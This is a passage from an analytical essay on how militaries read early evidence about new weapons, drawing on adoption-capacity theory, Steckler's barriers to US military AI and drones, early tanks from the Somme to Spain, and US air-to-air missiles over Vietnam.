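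This test is difficult to apply in wartime, because war tends to improve the evidence and loosen the limits on capacity at the same time. Some senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones because they seemed low-tech, and Steckler reports that demand from the front eventually overrode their doubts. By then they had better evidence, but they were also losing territory and could not wait. The two effects are easier to separate in peacetime, when researchers can look for cases where a military's budget grew without a new battle to learn from, or where a foreign battle provided new evidence while the budget did not grow.

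A military's organisation also shapes what its officers believe about a weapon. The Royal Navy saw the carrier as a spotter for its battleships because it was already good at fighting with them, and Steckler describes the US Army treating drones mainly as an aid to helicopter pilots. A military that rarely experiments also has few results of its own to compare with reports from abroad. Its officers may sincerely doubt a weapon whatever the evidence, and a researcher who looked only at spending would wrongly conclude that they believed in it but couldn't act. Internal papers can show what the staff thought before the decision.

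### Can anyone measure capacity separately from success?

The Yale review criticises Horowitz for never properly defining organisational capital, which makes it tempting to infer from a state's success that it had enough. An organisation's age is also a doubtful indicator, since old organisations may have survived because they adapt well. The review also finds his standard for success too strict. He seems to require something close to an American carrier group, which excludes France's *Charles de Gaulle*.

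The theory also largely leaves out how badly a state wants an innovation. According to the review, North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, while South Korea abandoned its programme once it had American nuclear protection. Horowitz replies that motive may predict which states try to adopt an innovation but not which succeed, and that analysts often infer a threat from the adoption they are trying to explain. He also claims only that capacity is necessary, not that it accounts for most of the variation.

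North Korea remains a problem for the financial half of the theory. States typically spend between 1% and 10% of GDP on their armed forces, so a frightened government can multiply its military budget. It can't raise organisational capital as easily, so this objection is weaker against the organisational half of the theory.

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli (2014) reanalysed Horowitz's work on suicide bombing. After correcting problems in its research design, they found that the case no longer supported adoption-capacity theory. They argued that groups adopted the tactic to overcome technologically superior enemies.

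*Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) describes how Horowitz calculated the ages of the 233 terrorist groups he studied. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so two groups that each lasted a year, one founded in 2005 and the other in 1983, had ages of 1 and 23. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These 18 may have adopted it because the tactic was famous by then, not because young groups are flexible.

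The Gillis also added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. With that included, the theory's key variable was not statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of nine models. Horowitz answered that suicide bombers mostly attack static targets such as police stations, so an enemy's tanks do little to explain why groups adopt the tactic. He also said his core prediction concerned whether a group formed before or after 1981, the year he uses for the innovation's debut.

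Neither side had a good measure of motive, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that organisation has no effect. But the Gillis' main objection holds. Without separate evidence of what a group wanted, Horowitz's method counts every group that chose not to adopt as one that could not. Failed attempts are more informative because they show that the group wanted to adopt. Horowitz names one such group, Colombia's FARC, which reportedly tried suicide bombing and failed.

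### The same critics on drones

Gilli and Gilli agree with Horowitz that organisational problems limit the spread of military innovations, and they applied the idea to drones. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) challenges the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) summarise the argument that drones need complex and costly support, and users with experience in coordinating many advanced systems. They concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) adds that rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time. Such simple countermeasures would limit the effect of drones even if more than 80 countries had advanced models and the support to use them, which they did not.

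Ten years later the forecast looks partly right. Jamming has become a main defence against drones, and organisation still matters a great deal. Ukraine has more than 30 drone training centres and trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025, according to Steckler. But the Gillis were thinking of advanced aircraft with elaborate support, and most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, so an army can afford to lose many of them. Ukraine also built much of its drone organisation during the war. Capacity seems able to grow quickly in a country under attack, so it is risky to forecast a state's wartime performance from its peacetime organisation.

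### Technologies that arrive late and everywhere

AI may be too broad to count as one innovation. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, compare it to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, spread into a wide range of uses and need changes in related technologies before they deliver their full benefits. Their military effects come slowly and through many channels, including a more productive arms industry. The dynamo appeared in 1866 and the transformer in 1886, but electrical innovations took decades to spread through the armed forces, where they changed communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons.

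In 1904 Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak to let it exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russian electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Yet Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines, a narrower technology, which suggests that general military backwardness did not cause the gap in electricity. An observer in 1904 who ranked the two countries by their use of electricity in battle could have put Russia ahead.

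Horowitz also compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. In 2018 he wrote that no military use of AI yet counted as a military innovation, because armed forces had not changed how they fought. He did not think any of these uses was comparable even to the first use of the tank in the First World War. Since his theory covers major military innovations, he said it needed adapting before anyone could apply it to AI.

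In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, an essay from about 2020, Horowitz considers each military use of AI separately. Software that helps people identify targets would not disrupt an air force much. Replacing a small number of expensive fighters with cheap swarms, with one pilot overseeing many aircraft, would disrupt the US Air Force enormously. The American record so far fits this distinction. Steckler finds that AI plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects more trouble with autonomous drones. This is weak support for the theory, because drones are also technically harder.

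The two accounts disagree about who will benefit. Horowitz expects most military uses of AI to spread quickly, since companies and universities do much of the research and merely knowing that an algorithm can do something helps rivals copy it. Ding and Dafoe expect lasting advantages for militaries with close ties to a strong civilian industry. Both could be right if algorithms spread quickly but the skill to use them does not. Electricity is an imperfect guide to AI, because a state can copy software far more easily than it can build power stations. But Ding and Dafoe offer observers of a first campaign the more useful warning, that the performance of one AI weapon is a poor measure of what AI will eventually do for the army that uses it.

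### Eight barriers, and what a major war would remove

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who is now a researcher at the GovAI institute, gives the most detailed account of what capacity means in practice. Drawing on Horowitz and Ding, he uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight barriers to adopting AI in the American military, and asks which would remain in a total war with an adversary such as China.

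| Barrier | American example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the batteries and computing power that capable AI needs | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | Senior leaders favour the platforms on which they built their careers | Resistance at first, then change under pressure |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had one office manage the Switchblade drone and another its munition | Much faster decisions |
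| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Output would rise, but shortages of key parts and high labour costs would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout drone helicopter flew in 2013 but got clearance for operations only in 2019 | Faster, though commanders would still want a minimum of safety |
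| Integration | Units need new doctrine and training, and ways to share airspace and radio frequencies | Still slow and complex |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Some steps would speed up, but people would keep the authority |

Militaries tend to overcome barriers of money and permission sooner than barriers of physical supply and learning. Steckler's precedents fit this pattern. The United States set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and the aircraft suffered more losses from engine problems than from enemy fire. In May 2023, Washington agreed to send F-16s to Ukraine. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

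Steckler's forecast is an informed but untested judgement, because it relies on analogies and on interviews and experience drawn largely from people who have struggled with the system. If it is right, American autonomous drones would enter a major war in large numbers before units knew how to fight with them, and their first results would probably be worse than the technology could achieve.

Some barriers to adoption, such as testing, are useful. Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep and expand its testing capacity, because a weapon that arrives too early can get people killed and lose its users' trust. In Vietnam, marines were left with a rifle that was highly prone to failure because the military fielded the M16 too quickly.

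## How did armies read the first tanks, from the Somme to Spain?

The early history of the tank lets us test these ideas over a long period. The British and German commands drew conclusions about the tank within weeks of its first battle in 1916, and six powers had another chance to judge it in Spain twenty years later.

### The Somme, 1916

The first tanks reached France in mid-August 1916, according to the National Army Museum. They fought on 15 September around the villages of Flers and Courcelette, in the third month of the Battle of the Somme. Some staff officers wanted to wait until there were enough tanks for a mass attack, but Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, wanted to use them at once. Many crews had never seen battle. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* quotes a gunner who remembered inadequate briefings and almost no cooperation with the infantry.

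Britain had 49 tanks for the attack, but accounts differ on what became of them. The Tank Museum counts 32 at the start line and 18 in action. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Tanks and Tank Warfare* has 31 crossing the German lines. Fasse's (2007) German dissertation on the tank and the defences against it, *Im Zeichen des „Tankdrachen“*, gives 36 starters and cites a reconstruction from original records in which 27 reached the German front line. In the most widely quoted tally, only nine went ahead of the infantry, as most of the tanks were meant to. Depending on the count, between 18% and 63% of the 49 tanks succeeded. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of success, but the counts of 31 tanks crossing the German lines and 27 reaching them contradict each other.

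Most of the failures had little to do with the enemy. Of the six tanks that went in with the Canadians at Courcelette, two got stuck after steering trouble, a third got stuck after a shell hit its steering wheels, and a fourth threw a track. Elsewhere two tanks fired on British troops by mistake, and others had to turn back for fuel. But four tanks helped clear Flers, one driving up the main street with cheering infantry behind it and three going round the eastern side. On 26 September a single tank, supported by an aircraft and infantry with grenades, took a trench near Gueudecourt and 370 prisoners for five British casualties. Fasse finds that tanks did best where they fought closely with infantry, so even the first weeks gave some evidence for combined arms.

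Haig drew the simpler lesson that "wherever the tanks advanced, we took our objectives", and that where they did not, the attack failed. Fasse's account contradicts both claims. At Combles a tank supported the infantry for several hours, but the attack failed. At High Wood the attackers had no working tanks left by noon, but the infantry still took the wood, with terrible losses.

Haig's decision to order 1,000 more tanks was sounder than this argument for it. Training and better engineering could fix many of the faults, and the possible gain was large. The three tanks that went round Flers carried a total of 24 men but had at least the firepower of a machine-gun company. Sceptical officials cancelled the order, and it survived only because Albert Stern, who was responsible for tank production, appealed to the minister David Lloyd George. But Haig valued the tank as an aid to the infantry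 and kept the army's normal methods of attack, and the infantry and tank crews had little time to train together.

### How the German command lost interest

For the autumn of 1916, the orders and reports in Fasse's dissertation contradict the common view, repeated in a post on the Oxford University Press blog, that the Somme convinced the German High Command that tanks had no future. The Germans had no captured tank to examine, so their staffs relied on prisoners and distant sightings. By late October one army group had circulated descriptions of four types, including an egg-shaped vehicle on wheels. The German Sixth Army attributed most of the tanks' success to surprise, but admitted that the tanks had caused panic in places.

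The high command took the threat seriously, which was sensible given how little it knew. On 23 October Erich Ludendorff, who ran the German war effort with Paul von Hindenburg, asked the War Ministry to speed up the design and mass production of German tanks and to supply an effective anti-tank weapon just as urgently. In January 1917 the command ordered 50 anti-tank batteries of six guns each.

The German command's attitude changed in 1917. On 11 April, during the Battle of Arras, German troops captured a British tank at Bullecourt. Firing trials showed that steel-cored machine-gun bullets reliably pierced it, but according to The Tank Museum's *German Responses to the Tank*, the Germans never learned that this tank was unarmoured. French tanks made a poor debut on 16 April. The museum says these experiences persuaded the Germans to scale back work on their own tank and disband several anti-tank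 batteries.

Fasse's dates suggest that the captured tank mattered less than this. The high command had turned against giving tank production top priority by mid-February, and it confirmed the decision on 6 April, before Bullecourt. The firing trials gave it another reason to keep to that decision.

The high command also had evidence that should have made it doubt the trials. Intelligence reports had warned in January that improved tanks with thicker armour were coming. On 19 April the chief of staff of a corps-level command at Arras wrote that the high command was underestimating the danger. In May the high command nevertheless ordered the army to disband the anti-tank batteries, partly because one army group had lost 47 of the guns. The battery commanders complained mainly that nobody relieved their crews, supplied them with horses or told them what was happening around them. The high command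 could have tried to fix these failures of integration.

Army staffs raised no objection because they thought ordinary field guns could stop tanks, and they were largely right. The Mark IV, which appeared later in 1917, resisted the steel-cored bullets but was no better protected against field-gun shells. But the Germans wrongly assumed, despite warnings, that the next British tank would be like the last one. They also removed the heavy guns closest to the infantry, the troops most likely to panic.

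### Cambrai, 1917

On 20 November 1917 Britain attacked the Hindenburg Line, a belt of German defences, near Cambrai with more than 400 Mark IV tanks. The tanks flattened the barbed wire, so the artillery could skip the days of shelling that usually warned the defenders. The attackers advanced up to about five miles on the first day, exceptionally far for the Western Front. But more than a third of the tanks were out of action by evening, and the British had too few reserves to exploit the gap. On 30 November the Germans counter-attacked without tanks and retook much of the ground within days.

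The battle therefore supported two different lessons. British tank officers could cite the first day as evidence for tanks, while Hindenburg, in *The Battle of Cambrai*, credited the success of the counter-attack to surprise and saw in it a lesson for the future. His was a fair reading of the German attack, but it missed that the British could not have achieved surprise so easily without tanks to deal with the wire.

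After Cambrai the Germans trained gunners to fire directly at tanks, added obstacles and produced a 13-millimetre anti-tank rifle, according to Roads to the Great War's *The German Response to Success of Tanks* (2014). But the high command remained reluctant to make a major effort with tanks of its own. By the armistice Germany could field 45 front-line tanks against the Allies' 3,500, according to Oxford University Press.

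The anti-tank rifle offers some evidence on whether the German command doubted the tank or lacked the factories to respond to it. In September 1917 a German army group reported that the state of the arms industry ruled out mass production of a small anti-tank weapon. That obstacle largely disappeared once the need seemed urgent, and deliveries of the rifle began in May 1918. Fasse therefore doubts that industry alone explains why German troops had no such weapon in 1917.

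Tanks need far more steel, engines and skilled labour than rifles, so industrial limits explain more of Germany's shortage of tanks than they would a shortage of rifles. Countering a weapon instead of copying it is also a legitimate response in adoption-capacity theory, and a country short of materials could reasonably choose it. The stronger criticism of the German command is that it also cut its anti-tank defences in the spring of 1917.

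### Spain as a shared test

In the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, Germany and Italy supported General Franco's Nationalists, and the Soviet Union supported the Republican government. The Republic received Soviet T-26 tanks with 45-millimetre guns. Germany's Panzer I had only machine guns, and Italy's main vehicle, a small "tankette", was weaker still. *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026), a study for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, compares the lessons six outside powers drew from the fighting.

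| Power | Presence in Spain | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17,000–19,000 troops in rotation, never more than 6,000 at once | Tied tanks more closely to infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns |
| Italy | More than 80,000 troops, with whole divisions staying for long periods | Went to war in 1940 with the same weaknesses |
| Soviet Union | 2,000–3,000 advisers and other personnel | Improved its tanks but broke up its large mechanised formations in 1939 |
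| Britain | Attachés and other visitors | Bought anti-tank guns faster but neglected the organisation and radios of armoured divisions |
| France | Attachés | Kept its defensive, centrally controlled doctrine |
| United States | A few attachés | Changed little |

According to Searle's *Ideology and Total War*, military historians broadly agree that Germany learned the key lessons of the Spanish Civil War and the Soviet Union did not. Searle argues that they have over-simplified the war's part in European military debates. Their view also relies heavily on the later German victories of 1939–41, which had many other causes.

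Germany did interpret its own failures well. When the Panzer I suffered heavy losses against the T-26, German officers blamed thin armour, weak guns and poor support from other arms, all of which they could change, rather than concluding that tanks had little future. But a historian quoted by Rehman says that Spain "reinforced" the army's existing belief in combined arms. Germany had formed its first panzer divisions in 1935, the year before the war began, so the fighting mostly helped it improve a force it had already chosen to build.

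Italy fought in Spain but drew poor lessons from it. At Guadalajara in March 1937, mud slowed the Italian motorised columns, aircraft struck their supply lines and reserves, and Republican counter-attacks drove them back. Units sometimes filed combat reports, but nobody analysed them systematically. Rehman blames the lack of a strong general staff, rivalry between the services, and a regime that cared more about propaganda than about tactical results. Germany also sent its men home after nine to twelve months to pass on what they had learned, whereas Italian divisions stayed in Spain and did not share their experience. Because the failures were its own, Italy had some of the best evidence available to any power at the time. It still read that evidence poorly, mostly because of its organisation and politics.

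### Why the Red Army broke up its mechanised formations

Soviet observers in Spain reported that tanks scattered among the infantry suffered heavy losses and achieved little. These reports supported Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky's case for large mechanised formations that could drive deep behind enemy lines. But Stalin's regime executed Tukhachevsky in June 1937 and purged the theorists around him, and officers who returned from Spain came under suspicion. In 1939 the army disbanded its large mechanised formations and distributed their tanks among infantry divisions. Rehman argues that the army knew the evidence but could no longer openly defend ideas associated with "enemies of the people".

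This explanation is strong but incomplete, because Spain also provided evidence against massed tanks. At Brunete in July 1937, the Republic attacked with 120 T-26s, 59,000 men and 150 aircraft, and suffered heavy tank losses. Another Republican tank attack failed at Fuentes de Ebro later that year. Many officers in the French and British armies, which had not been purged, also concluded from Spain that well-prepared defenders could stop tanks. A Soviet officer with nothing to fear could have reached the same view.

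The purge is a better explanation for why nobody effectively challenged that view. The dates fit both explanations. The formations outlasted Tukhachevsky by about two years, but the terror continued through 1938, and new reports were arriving from Spain throughout.

Two veterans of the Republican side drew very different lessons about tanks. Ferdinand Miksche, a Czech officer who was advising a corps staff at Brunete, became convinced that future wars would use tanks in mass, supported by aircraft. Tom Wintringham, a British Communist who fought in the International Brigades, cited the tank losses at Brunete as evidence that tanks could not solve the problems of attack. Searle credits Miksche with the better understanding. But Wintringham's judgement looks less foolish given the evidence he had, because he finished his book before the Second World War began, while Miksche published his in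 1941, after Germany had defeated Poland and France.

The Soviet decision to abolish large tank formations was still a poor one. Tanks had failed in Spain both when scattered and when massed, often with little coordination or radio contact. This justified more experiments with large formations but did not justify replacing them with an arrangement that Soviet observers had already criticised. Politics was probably the main reason for the decision, although the Spanish evidence deserves more weight than Rehman gives it. The Red Army did learn about tank design from Spain. According to Rehman, the T-26's weakness against German 37-millimetre guns influenced the later T-34. Soviet engineers could presumably recommend thicker armour without seeming to defend a disgraced marshal.

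### What Britain saw and what it expected to see

Rehman thinks that Britain collected enough information about Spain but interpreted it badly. Judging by Searle's account, the collection was poor too. The Foreign Office at first opposed sending a military representative to Franco's forces, and the assistant attaché on the Republican side supplied little of military value. One report from an attaché's office relied on the two sides' press releases. Major C.A. de Linde, an assistant attaché based in Paris, seems to have spent only about two weeks at the Nationalist front. In July 1938 General Sir Hugh Elles, who had commanded Britain's tanks in 1917, complained that he still lacked useful technical data for his work on anti-aircraft guns. But intelligence on air warfare became detailed by the end of the war.

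Many reports also showed prejudice, explaining events by the Spanish "national character". One from December 1938 attributed swings between despair and overconfidence partly to the climate. Officers who thought the Spanish were poor soldiers could blame them for every failed attack, so they had less reason to look for other causes. Searle concludes that this prejudice led officers to ignore important lessons.

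Ideology affected who went to Spain, whom they met and what they said afterwards. Many British officers feared Communism more than Fascism and preferred to visit Franco's side. Wing-Commander A. James, a Conservative-leaning member of Parliament who visited, told military intelligence that the Nationalists owed their efficiency to German advisers. Three days later, he played down the importance of foreign aid in a speech to the House of Commons.

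Political bias did not always lead to bad military analysis. J.F.C. Fuller, a retired general and a member of the British Union of Fascists, reported from Franco's side for the War Office, whose director of military operations and intelligence found the first report less partisan than most. Fuller thought the fighting offered no clear lessons about tanks for a European war because of the troops' poor training, the types of tank and the terrain. Rehman treats this as an example of observers dismissing Spain too easily, while Searle thinks Fuller kept sight of the larger picture. Searle has the better case on tanks, because Fuller did not mistake the failure of badly used tanks for a failure of the weapon. But Fuller went too far in saying there was little to learn about tactics, since the reasons for those failures were worth studying.

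Basil Liddell Hart, Britain's most influential military commentator, supported the Republic but made a different mistake. By 1938 he was arguing that Spain had begun to prove the defence stronger than the attack. This suited his case from before the war that Britain should avoid committing an army to the Continent. He had not visited Spain and depended on second-hand accounts.

The War Office reached a similar conclusion about defence, even though its observers had reported the main problem, which was that commanders sent Republican tanks forward without enough infantry. Rehman adds that the attacks also lacked coordinated artillery and proper radio communications. The War Office should have tested whether British tanks would do better with this support, but it took the failures as confirmation that anti-tank guns had limited what armoured formations could do. It sensibly bought its two-pounder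 anti-tank gun faster but continued to underinvest in the organisation and communications that armoured divisions needed. The War Office misread evidence it already had, and its existing beliefs explain this better than ideology does.

French attachés saw even more clearly that tanks needed better radios and that anti-tank guns worked best alongside infantry. Their superiors fitted these reports into a doctrine of slow, centrally controlled battle, and treated examples of rapid armoured advance as peculiar to a civil war. In the United States, supporters of the tank often dismissed the evidence from Spain too, arguing that its hills, vineyards and villages made it a bad place to judge armour. They had a point about the terrain, but the argument also made it easier for them to keep their existing beliefs.

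Britain made the opposite error about bombing. The destruction of Guernica in April 1937 strengthened the belief that bombers would always get through and that air attack would break civilian morale. But Guernica was a small town, and the German air force of 1937 could not have levelled a large city. Fighters defending Madrid had already shown they could make bombing much less effective, and some British observers reported that Spanish civilians were coping unexpectedly well. Not every response to the exaggerated fear was wasteful, since Britain was already building the air defences it would need in 1940.

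## What did the US Navy and Air Force learn from missiles that failed over Vietnam?

Between 1965 and 1968 the US Navy and Air Force fought over North Vietnam with the same fighter, the F-4 Phantom, and much the same missiles. Within months, both services noticed that they were doing worse than they had expected, but they explained the failure differently. When the bombing resumed in 1972 after a pause of more than three years, their results differed widely.

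### Why the F-4 had no gun

The F-4 carried two kinds of missile. The Sparrow (AIM-7) homed on radar energy that the fighter bounced off the target, so the crew had to keep their radar locked on until the missile hit. In theory it could strike from any direction and from beyond visual range. The Sidewinder (AIM-9) homed on heat, and crews had to fire the early versions from within a narrow cone behind the target's exhaust. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that pre-war operational tests predicted hit rates of 71% for the Sparrow and 65% for the Sidewinder.

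Almost all of those tests used high-flying drones that did not manoeuvre, many with artificially strengthened radar reflections. Technicians stored and handled the test missiles carefully. When one failed, testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test rather than the design.

The tests suited the war both services had in mind, against Soviet bombers. Fino (2010), in *All the Missiles Work*, a study of the Air Force's air-to-air weapons, gives four reasons why the F-4's designers chose missiles alone. Missiles weighed less than guns. They cost far less than an aircraft, which would be in danger if it had to get close enough to the enemy to use a gun. In theory, they reduced the crew's work to pushing a button. Engineers could also move guidance tasks between the missile and the aircraft as technology changed.

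The Air Force adopted the Navy's F-4 fighter in the early 1960s and asked for seven changes, but not for a gun. When a colonel argued for one, General William Momyer replied, "There will be a gun in the F-4 over my dead body."

The Air Force already had reasons to doubt that a fighter could rely on missiles alone. It had fought small, agile MiGs in Korea. Over eight months in 1956, only 7 of 48 test launches of its own Falcon missile intercepted the target. In 1964 it planned 46 Sparrow shots to evaluate its version of the F-4, but crews managed only four launches, and the scoring equipment failed on all of them. A missile-only fighter was a defensible choice for shooting down bombers, but the Air Force also expected the F-4 to fight other fighters, and relying only on missiles for that was an overreaction to results from easy targets.

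### One kill for every ten attempts

*Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion 2015) reports that 27 of the 340 Sparrows fired from 1965 to 1968 hit their targets (8%), as did 29 of the 187 Sidewinders (16%). American forces shot down 118 MiGs in those years and lost 55 aircraft in air combat, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. The Air Force had claimed 13.9 to 1 for the last part of the Korean War. That benchmark may have been too high, since pilots often overclaim. Stillion notes that between December 1950 and July 1951, American F-86 pilots claimed 45 victories when the Soviets had lost 19 MiGs. Even if the Korean ratio was inflated, the missiles' hit rates over Vietnam were very poor.

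Even working missiles were hard to use at long range. Crews could rarely tell a distant MiG from one of the many American aircraft nearby, because the electronic equipment that identified friendly aircraft often broke down. They usually flew close enough to see the target before firing, which wasted the Sparrow's range. Stillion finds only two confirmed kills beyond visual range in the whole war.

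A single miss could also have more than one cause. On 14 May 1967 Captain James Craig fired two Sparrows at MiG-17s near Hanoi. He launched the first without the radar lock it needed, but the mistake made no difference because the motor never fired. He seemed to have a lock for the second, but it also fell to the ground.

### How the Ault Report traced the faults

In 1968 Admiral Thomas Moorer, the new head of the Navy, told Captain Frank Ault to find out why Navy crews were shooting down so few MiGs and how to triple their performance. Naval Air Systems Command's resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report, found about one kill for every ten firing attempts. Earlier reviews had each examined one area, such as training or production, and had repeated the same recommendations with little effect.

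Ault instead examined the missile, the aircraft and its radar from manufacture through repair, with a separate team for each of five questions. Did industry deliver a well-made product? Did depots supply the carriers with missiles in good condition? Did ships and squadrons launch aircraft and missiles that were ready to fight? Did crews understand the system, and did its design suit air combat? Did the repair plants return sound equipment? The teams visited factories, depots, carriers and air stations. A conference of more than 200 people identified slightly over 200 problems.

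The most revealing evidence is a breakdown of the Sparrow's success at each step, a real version of the probability chain in the invented drone example. It compares newly built missiles in tests, the fleet's training shots in the United States, and combat shots.

| Chance that the step succeeds | New missiles in tests | Fleet training | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system and missile guidance | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
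| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All steps | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The Sparrow's success rate fell by more than half before combat, mostly because radars and missiles in the fleet were less reliable than new ones. The rate fell further in combat, mainly because of crew errors and motors that did not fire.

No single repair would have achieved the threefold gain that Moorer wanted. If the steps were independent, bringing crews in combat up to their training standard would have raised the success rate from 13% to 18%, and making the motors as reliable as new ones would have raised it to 17%. Bringing crews up to that standard and also restoring the control system and guidance to the standard of new equipment would have raised it to about 38%, roughly the gain he wanted.

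Ault's teams found causes of missile failure at every stage. The Navy had given manufacturers quality goals when it should have set requirements, and a shortage of money had cut short reliability studies. A defective Sparrow guidance unit took 270 to 296 days to travel from a carrier to the United States for repair and back. On the carriers, overstretched crews handled missiles alongside other ordnance, and the report warned that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs". Some squadrons went to war with aircraft that had never fired a missile.

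The fighter's computer calculated firing ranges for a high-flying bomber, so pilots had to judge by eye when a turning MiG at low altitude was within the missile's limits. On an instrumented range, even experienced pilots took about half their simulated shots outside those limits. Naval Air Systems Command recommended freezing the missiles' designs so that engineers could concentrate on reliability. It also asked for better maintenance, instrumented ranges and an advanced school for fighter crews, and warned that a dogfight missile would require a new design.

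### The Navy's school and the Air Force's equipment

The Navy set up the school, which became known as TOPGUN, at Miramar in California in late 1968, and the first class graduated in April 1969. Instructors with combat experience flew against their students in aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. They taught crews to recognise when a missile could hit, and to prefer the Sidewinder to the less reliable Sparrow. Graduates then taught their own squadrons. By mid-1972 more than 200 had completed the course.

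Some of the officers who helped Ault flew the Navy's F-8 fighter, which still had guns, and had run their own dogfighting programme before the war. They may have made Ault more likely to recommend a school, whatever the evidence showed, but they also already knew how to run one.

The Air Force drew on the Institute for Defense Analyses' Red Baron study, which found that many of the service's losses came when MiG-21s attacked almost unseen from behind. Angevine says the Air Force quickly concluded that its problems were largely technical. It fitted F-4s with gun pods, which scored four kills the first eight times crews fired them in 1967, and ordered a new version with an internal gun. It also replaced the Sidewinder on one model with the Falcon, whose coolant lasted only two minutes once the crew armed the missile. Within three months commanders decided to return to the Sidewinder.

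The technical diagnosis was partly right. A later Air Force analysis of 112 engagements, which Stillion cites, found that 80% of the crews shot down had not known an attack was coming. In the summer of 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a centre in Thailand that combined radar and intercepted radio messages to warn pilots about MiGs. The Air Force's kill ratio then rose to almost 4 to 1. MiGs shot down six of its aircraft after that, at least three of them while Teaball was out of action.

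The Air Force also knew that its pilots lacked training. Its six-month course included more than 100 missions against ground targets and only six against other aircraft. But it had promised that no pilot would serve a second tour in Southeast Asia until every pilot had served one, so it needed new crews quickly and judged that it could not reform the training system. In Horowitz's terms, the problem was a shortage of organisational capital as well as a mistaken belief. Many officers also thought that the service kept its four-aircraft formation, in which only the leaders normally fired, out of rivalry with the Navy, which used the two-aircraft alternative.

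### Was it the training?

Angevine's figures allow a rough comparison of air combat before and after the pause:

| Service | Late in the first campaign | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 MiGs for 6 aircraft, 1.5 to 1 (October 1967 to October 1968) | 24 MiGs for 2 aircraft, 12 to 1 |
| Air Force | 27 MiGs for 24 aircraft, 1.1 to 1 (October 1967 to March 1968) | 48 MiGs for 24 aircraft, 2 to 1 |

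The Navy's improvement is striking, but the numbers are small. Two more losses in 1972 would have halved its ratio to 6 to 1, still three times the Air Force's. The later Navy figure also covers only F-4 squadrons, while the earlier one covers Navy pilots in general. The early Air Force figure is doubtful, because Angevine elsewhere counts only 24 MiGs shot down by all American aircraft between July 1967 and March 1968. He also writes that the Air Force's ratio declined, but it fell only relative to the average for the whole first campaign and rose from its low point in 1967–68.

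The two services also had different versions of the Sidewinder. In the second campaign, Navy crews fired 50 of their new AIM-9Gs for 23 kills, a rate of 46%. The Air Force's newest version, the AIM-9J, scored four kills in 31 attempted launches, or 13%. The Air Force asked for the Navy's missile, but it did not fit the Air Force's launchers and electronics. If only 13% of the Navy's 50 shots had succeeded, the Navy would have shot down about six MiGs with the AIM-9G, and its kill ratio would have been between 3 and 4 to 1, close to the Air Force's with Teaball.

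That calculation overstates the missile's contribution, because each rate also reflects the skill of the crews who fired it. TOPGUN taught pilots to manoeuvre into the Sidewinder's firing zone and influenced which weapon they chose. The Navy used Sidewinders for 23 of its 24 kills, while the Air Force used Sparrows for 30 of its 48, even though two-thirds of the Sparrows that the services fired malfunctioned.

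The two services also fought in different places. They divided North Vietnam into seven areas, and the Navy's radar ships could warn and direct its crews along the coast. Controllers there had trained closely with TOPGUN graduates. Navy pilots returned for several cruises, so experience built up in their squadrons. The Air Force sent crews home after a year or 100 missions, and its fighter pilots' average experience in their aircraft type fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 by June 1968.

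Angevine still considers training the key difference. In post-war interviews, Air Force F-4 crews named the Navy's training programme as the most important reason for its higher ratio. Their testimony deserves some weight because they belonged to the rival service, though crews who resented their own preparation may have overstated the contrast. Navy crews who had fought in 1972 described their encounters with MiGs as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". The Navy also refused to fit gun pods and achieved a ratio of 12 to 1 with a fighter that had no gun, so the missing gun can't have been the main cause of the earlier failures.

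Training probably explains a large part of the Navy's improvement, but the evidence isn't enough to show how large. Comparing TOPGUN graduates with other Navy crews who flew with the same missiles and radar support would be a fairer test than comparing the two services.

### What a verdict in 1968 would have missed

The missiles eventually came close to the predictions made before the Vietnam War. Stillion calculates that in the 1991 Gulf War, US Air Force crews fired 67 Sparrows for 34 hits (51%) and 18 Sidewinders for 12 hits (67%). The Sidewinder figure excludes about 30 that F-16 pilots launched by mistake while switching weapon modes. Including them would lower the rate to about 25%, but those launches had more to do with the cockpit controls and crews than with the missile.

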